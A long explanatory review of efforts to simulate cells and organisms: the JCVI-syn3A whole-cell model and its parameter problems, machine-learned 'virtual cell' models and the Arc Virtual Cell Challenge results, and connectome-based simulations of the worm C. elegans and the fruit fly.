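The 2026 model uses placeholders for some of the genes whose functions are unknown, according to CLÉiRIGh (2026), in *‘Virtual cell’ captures most-basic process of life*, a blog post that reproduces a summary from *Nature*. The 2022 model, for example, copied every gene into RNA and made every protein, including those with unknown functions, so the simulated cell used resources to make them even if they did nothing afterwards. When the modellers knew that a reaction must happen but could not find a gene for it, they assumed that one of the uncharacterised proteins was responsible.

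This is a sensible way to get a simulated cell running, but a placeholder can make the model useless for certain questions. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest et al., 2019) identified 30 essential genes in JCVI-syn3A whose functions were unclear. Deleting any one of them kills a real cell. If the gene's protein does nothing in the model, deleting the gene would leave the simulated cell healthy, or even slightly better off because it no longer has to make the protein.

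Breuer and colleagues found that only 68% of the genes in their map of the cell's metabolism were strictly essential, and they suggested several more that could be removed. Existing knowledge or experiments supported 98% of the map's enzyme reactions, and most of what remains unknown about the cell is outside metabolism. ScienceBlog is wrong that all 493 genes are essential and that the cell has "no mystery pathways".

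Protein structure prediction can help here, because a protein whose function is unknown may have a shape similar to that of a better-known one. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* describes an effort to assign functions to all 452 protein-coding genes by combining predicted structures with evidence from evolution, protein interactions, and gene positions on the chromosome. These assignments are guesses until someone tests them. They also provide little information about how fast the proteins work. A modeller who knew that a protein transports an unidentified sugar would know which kind of equation to write, but not which numbers to put in it.

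### Rate constants nobody has measured

*Recent methods from statistical inference and machine learning to improve integrative modeling* (2024) notes that scientists do not know the functions and reaction rates of all the proteins in even a minimal cell. Many measurements also come from whole populations of cells, and the average may not match any single cell.

Many of the numbers missing for a simulation of an organism may hardly matter. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst and colleagues (2007) measured how much the behaviour of 17 published models, of processes such as cell signalling and daily rhythms, changed when they varied each model's constants, both one at a time and in combination. In every model, a few combinations had a strong effect and many others had almost none, a pattern they called "sloppiness".

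Suppose a drug attaches to a protein at a rate k<sub>on</sub> and comes off at a rate k<sub>off</sub>. At equilibrium, the share of protein with the drug attached depends on these rates only through their ratio, so a model with both rates ten times too high still predicts the share correctly. An experiment that measures only this share can determine the ratio precisely but not the individual rates.

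In general, let C be the mismatch between a model and the data. Close to the best fit, it grows as

C ≈ C<sub>0</sub> + ½ (λ<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + λ<sub>2</sub>φ<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + …)

where C<sub>0</sub> is the mismatch at the best fit. Each φ is a distance moved along one combination of the constants (measured on a logarithmic scale), and each λ gives the model's sensitivity to that combination. In the 17 models the λs were spread over many powers of ten. If one λ is a million times smaller than another, a modeller can go 1,000 times as far wrong in that direction before the fit suffers equally.

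Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded that modellers should fit all the constants together to data on the whole system and focus on the predictions rather than the individual values. In a signalling model with 48 constants, they found that measuring the constants one by one would give useful predictions only if the measurements were very precise and almost complete, because a single missing value could make many predictions unreliable.

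Their result makes whole-cell modelling look more feasible, but the 17 models covered far less than a whole cell. A constant can also be unimportant in one experiment and crucial in another. The drug's two rates do not separately affect the settled share, but they determine how long the effect lasts after a patient stops taking the drug. If a model is fitted to data from healthy cells, its predictions of a new drug's effect may depend on the combinations of constants that those data did not determine.

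The artificial force in the 2026 model provides a real example. In the cell, ring-shaped protein complexes called SMCs attach to DNA and reel it into loops, which helps to pull the two chromosomes apart. Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey‐Schulten (2026), in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, looked for the reason why this had not worked in the full simulation. They found that success depended mostly on one combination of constants, which they called loop coverage:

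loop coverage = N v τ / L

Coverage is Nvτ/L, where N is the number of active complexes on each chromosome, v is the speed at which they reel in DNA, τ is how long they stay attached, and L is the length of the chromosome. In the 2026 model, N was about 50, v was 500 base pairs a second and τ was 4 seconds, so coverage was 50 × 500 × 4 / 543,379, or about 0.18. The chromosomes separated reliably only when coverage was above about 1.

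The 4 seconds came from how often the chromosome program ran, not from a measurement. Similar complexes in *E. coli* stay attached for about 65 seconds. When Maytin and colleagues used times of 50 to 100 seconds, the chromosomes often separated without any artificial force, so a detail of the program had made it look as though the cell might have an undiscovered mechanism.

Loop coverage alone does not determine whether the chromosomes separate. Coverage is 1.84 with 20 complexes, a speed of 500 base pairs a second and a time of 100 seconds, and also with 50 complexes, a speed of 100 and a time of 200 seconds, but the chromosomes separate within the cycle only in the first case. The failure at the lower speed is a problem because SMCs in many bacteria move at about the speed of DNA copying, which in this cell is only 100 base pairs a second. The number of complexes is also uncertain, since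 one survey of the cell's proteins found about 202 copies of the main SMC protein and a later one found about 48. Maytin and colleagues replaced the metabolism in their model with simple growth curves, so they have not yet shown that the chromosomes would separate in the complete cell.

### Scaling up to a human body

A rough calculation gives some idea of how much computing power larger simulations would need. Six days is 8,640 minutes, so a 105-minute cycle that takes six days runs about 82 times slower than life. On two GPUs, each hour of the cell's life costs about 165 GPU-hours. If the cost grows in proportion to the cell's volume and to the time simulated,

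GPU-hours ≈ 165 × (volume relative to JCVI-syn3A) × (hours of life)

A newly divided JCVI-syn3A cell is 400 nanometres across and has a volume of about 0.034 cubic micrometres. A typical *E. coli* cell has a volume of about 1 cubic micrometre, or 30 times as much, and the table uses an assumed division time of one hour. For a human cell, the table uses a volume of 3,000 cubic micrometres, the middle of the range given earlier, and a cycle of 24 hours. The calculation for a whole body includes only cells with a nucleus, of which there are about 3 trillion.

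| Simulation | Volume relative to JCVI-syn3A | Time simulated | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCVI-syn3A | 1 | 105 minutes | about 290 |
| *E. coli* | 30 | 1 hour | about 5,000 |
| One human cell | 90,000 | 24 hours | about 360 million |
| Human body | 90,000 for each of 3 trillion cells | 24 hours | about 10<sup>21</sup> |

For comparison, Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 language model in 2024. Simulating one day in the life of a human cell would therefore take as many GPU-hours as a dozen such training runs. The true number would be somewhat lower, because Meta used faster GPUs than the Illinois team. More recent AI models have probably taken much more computation than Llama 3.1, so simulating a single human cell is not far beyond what the largest companies could do. If the work could be divided evenly, 180,000 GPUs would finish it in 82 days.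 Simulating a whole body for a day would take as much computation as about 30 trillion of Meta's training runs, which is not feasible.

The calculation could be far too pessimistic. Most of the extra volume in a larger cell holds more copies of the same molecules, and equations that treat amounts as continuous take no more computation to solve for a billion copies than for a thousand. Modellers could also ignore the positions of molecules where they hardly matter. The well-stirred model of 2022, which ignores position, took about four hours on ordinary processors to simulate up to two hours of life, so it ran at about half the speed of the living cell. Modellers would also not need to simulate every liver cell separately if a few representative cells, or a coarse-grained model of the tissue, gave the same answer.

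It could also be far too optimistic. A human cell has about 40 times as many genes as JCVI-syn3A, and it often makes several versions of a protein from one gene and then modifies them chemically, so a model would need more kinds of reactions as well as more molecules. A human cell also has a nucleus, other compartments, and an internal skeleton that molecules travel along. The time a randomly drifting molecule takes to cross a cell grows with the square of the distance, so crossing a human cell takes about 2,000 times as long as crossing JCVI-syn3A. This makes it riskier to treat the cell's contents as evenly mixed.

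Even the starting figure of 82 is too favorable. For every two seconds of the cell's life, the chromosome program simulates only microseconds of DNA movement, because simulating more would take too much computation. Maytin and colleagues found that the simulated DNA then clumped together, unlike the DNA in images of real cells. They compensated by temporarily tripling the DNA's thickness to spread it out again. This restored some of the space, but the DNA still pushed ribosomes towards the edge of the cell, where real ribosomes do not gather. The simulation may need more time, or it may be missing some force, such as the electrical repulsion between strands.

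Finer detail would also require more computation. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a model of JCVI-syn3A in which each bead stands for just a few atoms. It contains 7,193 proteins but is only half as wide as a real cell, to keep the computation manageable. It gives the molecules' positions at one moment and does not simulate the cell cycle. Another group is building a model that would follow the physical movement of molecules for minutes at a time. In *The matter/life nexus in biological cells* (2024), the group describes this model as "in its infancy".

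Computing power is not the main obstacle to simulating bacteria. At 5,000 GPU-hours, a simulated *E. coli* cell cycle would cost less than many university projects, yet the best model still has only about a quarter of the genes. A company can often improve an AI model by buying more processors, but a cell modeller with the same money would still have to pay biologists to find out what hundreds of proteins do and how fast they work.

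### Yeast and human cells

Yeast is the usual next step and the organism Hassabis hopes to simulate first. It has about 6,000 genes and, unlike a bacterium, keeps its DNA in a nucleus. *Centralizing data to unlock whole-cell models* (2021) cites a detailed model of how yeast divides and another model, WM_S288C, that its developers call a whole-cell model. Neither combines all the cell's processes with the positions of its molecules the way the 2026 bacterial model does.

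Spatial models of yeast still cover only small parts of the cell. *Spatially resolved reaction–diffusion modeling reveals effects of intracellular spatial heterogeneity* simulates one small network of genes, which yeast uses to digest the sugar galactose. The method is much the same as for JCVI-syn3A. One program tracks scarce molecules individually, another uses continuous equations for the sugar, and the two exchange results once per simulated second.

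Models of human cells mostly cover single processes or unusually simple cells. Researchers have used one spatial model to study how the layout of a human cell affects how its RNA is edited. In another project, researchers modelled the metabolism of individual people's red blood cells. Mature red blood cells are much easier to model than most human cells because they make no new proteins.

In *A blueprint for human whole-cell modeling* (2018), Szigeti and colleagues proposed an international Human Whole-Cell Modeling Project, with common standards and software so that many groups could each contribute a part. *Centralizing data to unlock whole-cell models* calls for a shared data warehouse, because the measurements modellers need are scattered across many papers and databases. The Illinois team has more modest plans. According to ScienceBlog, its next steps are a more realistic chromosome,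 polysomes and a working division ring for the same 493-gene bacterium.

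## Cell models learned from data

A mechanistic model of a human cell would need thousands of reaction rates that nobody has measured. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a neural network on measurements of real cells, then using it to predict what a cell will look like after someone switches off a gene or adds a drug. They usually call such a model a virtual cell. It has more in common with AlphaFold than with the simulated bacterium JCVI-syn3A, because it is meant to predict the end result without simulating the steps that lead to it.

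### From gene activity to a prediction

Most of the training data are counts of messenger RNA. A laboratory breaks open thousands of cells and counts the RNA copied from each gene, producing a list of up to 20,000 numbers for each cell. In an experiment called Perturb-seq, biologists first use a form of the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn one gene up or down in each cell. A tag in the cell shows which gene they changed.

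Charlotte Bunne and colleagues set out a programme for such models in *How to Build the Virtual Cell with Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They want a single numerical description of a cell's state that many kinds of measurement can feed into. Some networks would change this description and others would turn it back into something a biologist can read, such as a list of gene activities or a microscope image. If x is the measurement, z the description, p the perturbation and y the output, then

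z = encode(x),  z′ = change(z, p),  y = decode(z′)

No number in z has to stand for a particular molecule or reaction.

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released a model of this kind called State in June 2025. It consists of two networks, which Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026) describes. They work roughly as follows:

1. The first network, trained on 167 million cells that nobody had perturbed, turns a cell's gene activities into a shorter list of numbers. Similar cells get similar lists.
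2. A researcher gives the second network a set of untreated cells and the name of a perturbation.
3. The second network returns a set of cells as they should look afterwards. It learned to do this from more than 100 million perturbed cells, taken from 70 cell lines (populations that keep dividing in the laboratory).

State works with sets because counting a cell's RNA destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after a perturbation. In training, a computer compares a predicted crowd of cells, P, with a real one, O. If k measures how alike two cells are, the mismatch is

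average k(P, P′) + average k(O, O′) − 2 × average k(P, O)

The first two terms compare cells within each crowd, and the last compares cells in one crowd with cells in the other. With a suitable k, the result is zero only if the two crowds have the same make-up.

Geneformer, which Christina Theodoris and colleagues introduced in 2023, works more like a language model. It represents a cell as a list of genes, ranked by how active each is compared with its usual level. During training, the network guesses which genes have been hidden from the list. To predict the effect of switching off a gene, a researcher deletes it from the list and checks whether the network's description of the cell moves towards that of a healthy cell or a diseased one.

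### A baseline made of addition

In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested whether models like these had learned anything that simple arithmetic could not supply. They used data from an earlier experiment on human leukaemia cells, in which biologists increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 genes pairs at once. They trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then had them predict gene activity for the remaining pairs.

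Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested seven models. Geneformer, scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT and UCE are foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on very large collections of cells. GEARS and CPA were built specifically to predict the effects of perturbations. Geneformer, scBERT and UCE were not designed to output gene activities, so the researchers added a simple linear step to each.

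The first baseline predicts no change. The second adds the effects of the two single perturbations. The invented example below uses a logarithmic scale on which 1 unit means a doubling.

| Gene | Untreated | A turned up | B turned up | Sum predicts | Measured with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10.5 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Z | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6.5 |

For gene X, A adds 1 and B adds 2, so the additive baseline predicts 8 + 1 + 2 = 11. Its errors on the three genes are 0.5, 0 and 1.5, which gives a mean squared error of (0.25 + 0 + 2.25)/3, or about 0.83. Predicting no change gives errors of 2.5, 2 and 0.5, and a mean squared error of 3.5. The additive baseline's largest error is on gene Z, because A and B each raise Z on their own but hardly raise it together. A learned model can beat the baseline only by predicting such interactions.

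Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) reports that all seven models had larger errors than the additive baseline, and that none beat predicting no change. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues made the second comparison on interactions. The no-change baseline can find some interactions by accident, since it implies that the effects of A and B always cancel out.

*PRAXIS-VirtualCell* (Ma and Jiang, 2026) reports errors for GEARS, one of the seven models, on data from the same experiment. On 16 pairs of genes, GEARS had a mean squared error of 0.0057, compared with 0.0024 for an additive model, which did better on 15 of the pairs. GEARS is several years old, so this result is weak evidence about the newest models.

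Defenders of the models replied that the usual measures of error are badly calibrated. Suppose a perturbation changes 30 of 18,000 genes by 1 unit each. Predicting no change gives an average error of 30/18,000, or about 0.0017. A model that predicts all 30 changes exactly but is off by 0.01 on every other gene is far more useful to a biologist, yet its average error is about 0.01, about six times as large.

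This is a good reason to distrust results in which "no change" wins. It is a weaker reason to distrust wins by the additive baseline, which makes a different prediction for each pair of genes. Squaring the errors also helps, because a few large errors then count for more than thousands of tiny ones. When Ma and Jiang squared the errors, GEARS still did worse than the additive baseline.

Theodoris defends the models differently in a New York Times article that Infobae published in Spanish, saying they are valuable mainly because they suggest directions no person had thought of. Geneformer identified possible gene targets for treating heart disease and reducing the risk of an aortic aneurysm, and experiments on heart and aorta cells supported its suggestions. A model could suggest useful targets and still be bad at predicting 18,000 numbers. But a few successes don't show that Geneformer finds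 good targets more often than a simpler method would, and researchers would have to test suggestions from both to find out.

### The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute started an annual contest in 2025, hoping to do for cells what CASP had done for proteins. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the task. Arc turned down 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. Teams received some of the results and predicted the rest. Arc scored them in three ways:

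- The discrimination score measures whether the predicted effect of a perturbation is closer to its own true effect than to the effects of other perturbations.
- The differential expression score measures whether the prediction picks out the right set of genes as going up or down.
- The mean absolute error is the average error over all genes.

Almost every model did worse than the baseline on the third measure. Arc thinks random variation and measurement noise make it very hard to improve on the average cell. Arc also did not penalise teams for falling below the baseline, so they could ignore this measure and concentrate on the other two.

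That made a weakness in the discrimination score easier to exploit. Suppose turning down gene A raises two other genes by 4 units each, while turning down gene B raises the first by 1 unit and doesn't change the second. A model that tends to predict small changes gives 0.5 and 0.5 for A. This prediction is 3.5 + 3.5 = 7 units from the true effect of A but only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 unit from that of B, so the score matches it to B. Multiplying the prediction by 100 gives 50 and 50, which is 92 units from A and 99 from B. The score now matches it correctly to A, although the predicted changes are more than ten times too large.

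gmdbioinformatics, in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, reports that entrants discussed such tricks openly during the contest. One had raised his or her scores by transforming the data, and others replied that they had found the same thing. A team called Outlier published an analysis of the scaling effect, scaled its own predictions to suit the score, and came third. Arc says the effect is not exactly a bug, and that teams still had to capture real biology to do well on the differential expression score. It added a Generalist Prize partway through, based on seven measures, which Altos Labs won.

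A team from BioMap Research won the $100,000 first prize with a model that combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. The team reported that "purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines" on two of the three measures. The biotechnology company Turbine placed 15th of 337 teams, and third on the generalist ranking, with a simple linear model. In *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*, pablormier reported that the 14th-place team's model trained in minutes, and complained that the contest lacked biologically meaningful measures.

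### The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge

Arc made the task harder the next year. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict the effects of turning down genes in six cell lines. For each line, Arc gave them only untreated cells and the names of the genes. Three lines were used for practice and a public leaderboard, and results on the other three decided the winners. Arc combined six measures in the final ranking to make it harder to win by exploiting one of them.

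Arc announced the results in November. The scores below come from DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). Each score combines several measures, so a score of 0.44 does not mean that 44% of the predictions were right.

| Place | Team | Score | Data behind the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illumina | 0.4399 | its own Billion Cell Atlas, covering over 200 cell lines |
| 2 | FlowState | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets from 128 studies |
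| 3 | X-team (Xaira Therapeutics) | 0.3263 | over 37 million cells, from its own experiments and others' |

Only 0.0198 separated second place from seventh. According to Yenidüzen's *UKÜ ekibi Sanal Hücre Yarışması’nda dünya ikincisi oldu*, FlowState consisted of two independent researchers, one of them a fourth-year pharmacy student.

The leading teams whose methods are public all started with results from earlier experiments. Of the 300 genes in the final test, 298 already had results from two other human cell lines, and 277 had public results from the leukaemia line K562. The teams adjusted these results for the new cells. Illumina used statistical methods to decide how much weight to give each earlier experiment. Xaira combined the output of its large foundation model with earlier measurements and corrected the result statistically.

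Illumina's lead suggests that more and better data help, but Illumina also used a different method, and FlowState beat Xaira without private data. CellForge's developers called model design the main bottleneck, a claim that the 2026 results give more reason to doubt.

According to DeepTech深科技, Arc's analysis after the contest found that the models predicted responses that were too similar across different cells. For a given gene, the ten leading models predicted responses in different practice cell lines with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured responses had a similarity of only 0.55. The models had mostly learned what cells have in common, so they were weakest at predicting what makes a particular cell type different. David Burke, who sits on Arc's AI advisory board, said that the models so far add little to a real measurement from another cell line.

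The models also predicted too many changes. Turning down one gene usually caused significant changes in 22 to 44 others, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. Even if those 500 included every real change, about nine in ten would be wrong. Part of the excess may come from how the models generate cells, because a tiny change can count as significant if simulated cells vary less than real ones. Illumina's model came closest to the hidden measurements overall, but the company's description of its predictions as "highly accurate" is hard to reconcile with so many wrong predictions.

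Scores fell noticeably on one of the three final cell lines, which came from a brain tumour. A perturbation typically changed 102 genes in that line, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two. A model that does worst where a cell reacts most strongly would be a poor guide to drugs meant to have strong effects.

### How much data would be enough

In the 2025 contest, Arc measured about 1,000 cells for each perturbation. At that rate, turning down each of 20,000 genes in one type of cell would take 20 million cells, which is feasible. Doing the same in 1,000 types of cell would take 20 billion. There are about 200 million pairs of genes, so testing every pair in one type of cell would take 200 billion cells, about 2,000 times the number of perturbed cells used to train State.

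A model that learned general rules would not need data on all these combinations, just as AlphaFold did not need a measured structure for every protein. But nobody knows how many it would need. Biohub (2026), the research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, says an accurate model of the cell will take "orders of magnitude more data" than exists today.

The largest datasets are growing quickly. Tahoe-100M, from 2025, covers about 1,200 drugs in some 50 cell lines. Tahoe Therapeutics, which produced it, is working with Arc and Biohub on another that will have over 120 million cells and 225,000 combinations of drug and patient. It will average about 530 cells per combination, roughly half what Arc used.

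Google's *CellGemma* describes a new model trained on more than 564 million cell states. According to Google, the model captures nearly 50% more of the real biological signal than a simple statistical average, and it helped find drugs that make resistant tumour cells vulnerable to an immune therapy. Google made the comparison itself, and an average is an easier baseline to beat than the measurements from other cells that the leading teams used in Arc's contest.

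More cells may not be enough if the measurements are poor. Cellular Intelligence, a company that builds cell models, describes a study of more than 2,000 combinations of model, task and noise level. Performance depended consistently on measurement noise, as well as on model and dataset size. Many current techniques detect fewer than half the RNA molecules in a cell. If a technique detects 40% of them and a cell contains two RNA molecules from a gene, then 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) it will miss both and the gene will look inactive. Averaging many cells corrects for this when a researcher is studying the group, but it can't recover what was happening in one cell.

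General-purpose AI systems do not yet make up for the missing data. In *CellChain*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models questions about how cells respond, along with relevant evidence. The best scores were 57.5% for rating how much a cell needs a gene on a three-level scale, 75.5% for identifying an immune signal from four options, and 70.8% for picking which of two cell lines is more sensitive to a drug. These scores are all well above guessing, but a laboratory would still have to check the answers. Giving the models more kinds of evidence did not consistently help.

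Biohub committed $500 million of its own to the problem in April 2026. In October it announced a total of $1.8 billion (*International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data*, 2026). The US Department of Energy will provide more than $500 million over five years, and Google DeepMind, its sister company Isomorphic Labs and Meta will provide a combined $300 million. About $800 million of the total is new, since the rest is Biohub's April commitment and more than $500 million that the US government had already spent on data held by the National Institutes of Health.

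### Optimists and doubters

The protein designer David Baker, who shared the Nobel Prize with AlphaFold's creators, calls whole cells the next challenge. According to Infobae, he hopes to test engineered immune cells on a virtual cell before making them. The computer scientist Eric Xing expects doctors to try drugs on a virtual version of a patient's cells. Hani Goodarzi, a computational biologist at Arc, says the field has advanced so far in a year that it is hard to evaluate.

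Anders, who helped run the baseline test, says that big promises are good business when investors cannot judge them, and that he would not invest. Andrea Califano, a cancer biologist at Columbia University who heads Biohub's New York branch, expects AI to transform biology but sees a lot of hype. Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, thinks it will be many years before virtual cells work as scientists hope, and calls the term "aspirational" at best.

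Nearly all of them have something at stake. Baker and Xing co-founded GenBio AI, which sells virtual cells, and Baker also co-founded Xaira. Rives and Califano work for an organisation that is raising money for data, so they have a reason to say that current data fall short. They also disagree less than it first appears. When GenBio released a model in August 2026, Baker said in the company's announcement that it had not solved cellular biology, "at least not yet". The two sides differ mainly over how soon the models will be useful and how much to promise in the meantime. The 2026 contest supports the doubters about the models' current state, but it can't show how fast the models will improve.

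### Proteins, time, space and neighbours

A model trained on RNA can miss much of what a cell is doing. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, and Hu and Chen (2025) note in *Insights into Artificial Intelligence Virtual Cells* that the amount of a protein often follows the amount of its RNA only loosely. Many drugs act directly on a protein and may change RNA only later, or hardly at all. In *How did we get a regression model to the top*, the company Turbine calls RNA measurements a "fingerprint" of a state that nobody can observe directly, and recommends judging virtual cells by how well they answer users' practical questions, such as whether a drug kills a tumour cell.

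The data also contain little information about timing. A typical experiment gives one snapshot of the cells after the perturbation, so a model trained on it learns the state the cells reached but not when each gene changed. Researchers can estimate short-term trends from newly made RNA, or follow living cells under a microscope with a few glowing markers, but neither method gives a complete record of one cell over days. Hu and Chen also find that models do not yet handle dose, timing and combinations of treatments systematically, and that results from one laboratory often transfer poorly to another.

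Breaking a cell open also destroys the information about where its molecules were. The 2026 simulation of JCVI-syn3A could show molecules drifting apart and ending up in different daughter cells, which a list of gene activities cannot represent. The data also leave out neighbouring cells, because laboratories usually grow one cell line by itself. In the body, cells signal to each other, and a tumour cell surrounded by immune cells may react to a drug differently from the same cell in a dish. Newer methods measure RNA in slices of intact tissue, and some models use these measurements to account for a cell's neighbours. But the slices are usually of untreated tissue, and matching measurements from different machines is still difficult. Arc lists tissues that depend on their surroundings among the hardest to perturb, so data are scarcest for the tissues where doctors would most want predictions.

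With its model AIDO Cell, GenBio AI tries to deal with some of this. The company says the model covers DNA, RNA, proteins and the whole cell, and records the cell's state so that a user can apply several perturbations in a row and watch the effects accumulate. That would bring it closer to a simulation than a model that predicts one end state is. It currently covers two human cell lines, and in its main published example, it reproduced how the drug imatinib acts on leukaemia cells. Biologists have understood that mechanism for decades, so the example shows the system can recover known biology. A blind test with several perturbations in a row would be much harder, because any error in the first prediction would carry over into the next.

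## Simulating whole animals: worm, fly, mouse and human

Biologists have had a nearly complete map of the connections between neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. Nobody has yet turned the map into a simulation that biologists accept as a faithful copy of the worm's nervous system, let alone of the whole worm.

### What the worm's wiring leaves out

John White and his colleagues spent 15 years on the map. Their computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, was too weak for the job, so they traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed images. Zanichelli and colleagues count about 5,000 chemical synapses in the map, 2,000 contacts between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let current pass directly from one neuron to another.

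In the 1990s, modellers began building simulations from what they knew of the worm. A 2025 essay in Asterisk, by a researcher who is building a worm simulation, describes a 2004 model from Hiroshima University. The simulated worm reacted to virtual pokes on its head, but did little else. The team didn't know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that made the worm react correctly. As with the lobster circuit described earlier, many different sets of values could probably have produced the same reaction, so a correct reaction was weak evidence that the values were right.

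A connectome shows which neurons connect, but often not whether one excites or inhibits the other, or how strongly. Suppose neuron A excites C with a strength of 3, and also acts on C through B with a strength of 2. The wiring diagram is the same whether B excites or inhibits C, but the total effect is 3 + 2 = 5 if B excites C and 3 − 2 = 1 if B inhibits it. In the worm, a neuron called AFD excites its neighbour AIY, even though the genes active in AFD suggest that it should inhibit AIY. This happens because AFD also releases a different kind of signalling molecule.

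That molecule is a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signal. The worm has over 300 of them, and they can drift through the body and affect neurons that have no synapse with the sender. Researchers have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors, but none appear on the wiring diagram.

To measure the missing values, researchers used to attach an electrode to each neuron, which they could do for about three neurons at a time. Newer methods use light. Biologists add some genes that make the worm's neurons glow when active, and others that let a flash of light switch a neuron on.

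### Comparing the wiring with real signals

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used both methods at once to test how well the wiring predicts the spread of signals. They held each worm still, activated one neuron in its head every 30 seconds, and recorded how the others responded. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

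Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response. Directly connected pairs were more likely to pass, so the wiring matters. But a large fraction of them reliably showed no response, and some pairs without a direct connection responded strongly.

Signals can also travel through intermediate neurons, so Randi and colleagues built a simulation that included every path. They took the connection strengths from the connectome and estimated the signs from gene activity. The simulation did better than chance at separating strong responses from weak ones, but overall its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Fitting the signs and strengths to the measurements helped, but the agreement was still poor as long as the model could use only the connections in the connectome.

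Some of the missing signals were chemical. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides and some related molecules. In normal worms, activating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that it has no direct connection to. In the mutants, those responses were weak or absent. They found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, often about as fast as neurons that use synapses.

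The measured responses also predicted better than the wiring which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. This is good evidence that modellers need measurements of activity as well as a map. The experiment was limited to immobile worms from an engineered strain that, even when free, crawls at less than a fifth of the normal speed. Some of the simulation's errors may also come from its assumptions about timing, but those assumptions can't explain why neurons with a synapse between them failed to respond.

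A learned model can avoid some of these problems by predicting activity without representing its causes. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. They received no sensory input and did not control a body, so they could not show how a worm would react to being poked.

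### OpenWorm and BAAIWorm

OpenWorm, the best-known attempt to simulate the whole worm, began in 2011 as an open project run largely by volunteers. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) wrote in *OpenWorm* that the project aimed to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. One program simulates the neurons, and another represents the worm's soft body and the fluid around it as about 100,000 particles. Signals from the neurons make simulated muscles contract, which bends the body.

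The OpenWorm roadmap (2026) describes the project's current simulation, which has 302 neurons, all of the same type, and 95 muscles. The neurons act on the body, but the body does not yet send signals back, so the simulated worm cannot sense what it touches. The standard demonstration covers 15 milliseconds of movement, and making a video longer than two seconds uses up the computer's memory.

The roadmap also says that the simulated worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency are within 15% of a real worm's. This claim is hard to assess because a crawling worm takes a second or more to complete one wave, and the software that automatically checks movement is broken.

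The plan is to go from this to an adult worm with all 959 of its non-reproductive cells, in stages:

| Planned stage | What it would add | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | reliable software and automatic checks | June 2026 |
| Phase 3 | 128 types of neuron instead of one | September 2026 |
| Phase 4 | a sense of touch, and 31,479 interactions between neuropeptides and receptors | December 2026 |
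| By the end of Phase 6 | intestine, skin, reproductive system and the other remaining cells | – |

To pass the third phase, the model's activity must have a correlation of more than 0.5 with Randi and colleagues' measurements. This is a sensible test because the project did not choose the data to suit its model. But the roadmap still lists the first phase as "proposed". OpenWorm estimates that phase at about 133 hours of work, less than a month for one full-time programmer, yet none of its five tasks has a named person in charge. The project seems to be short of people as well as biological data, since a lack of data does not explain this delay.

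BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, simulates 136 of a worm's neurons, each with a realistic shape and several kinds of ion channel, and connects them to a soft body in a three-dimensional environment. The neurons respond to the body's surroundings and control its movement. The simulated worm can crawl towards food in a zigzag path, as real worms do.

BAAIWorm also depends heavily on assumptions. Electrical recordings exist for only a few kinds of worm neuron, so Zhao and colleagues fitted their model to five of those kinds and gave other neurons similar properties according to their function. They adjusted the connection strengths until the simulated neurons were active together in roughly the same combinations as real ones. A fitted layer then turned the neurons' activity into muscle contractions. The zigzag path shows that a network with roughly realistic activity can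 steer a worm's body, but the real worm may use different settings. BAAIWorm also includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, well short of the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a "whole brain" model.

### How a fly's wiring became a model

The adult fruit fly's brain has several hundred times as many neurons as the whole worm, but a very simple model has simulated it surprisingly successfully. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated about 127,400 neurons with some 50 million synaptic connections. They took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from the connectome. A separate program had predicted from images of the synapses the chemical each neuron releases, which usually indicates whether the neuron excites or inhibits others.

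Every neuron in the model follows the same two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v<sub>rest</sub>)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

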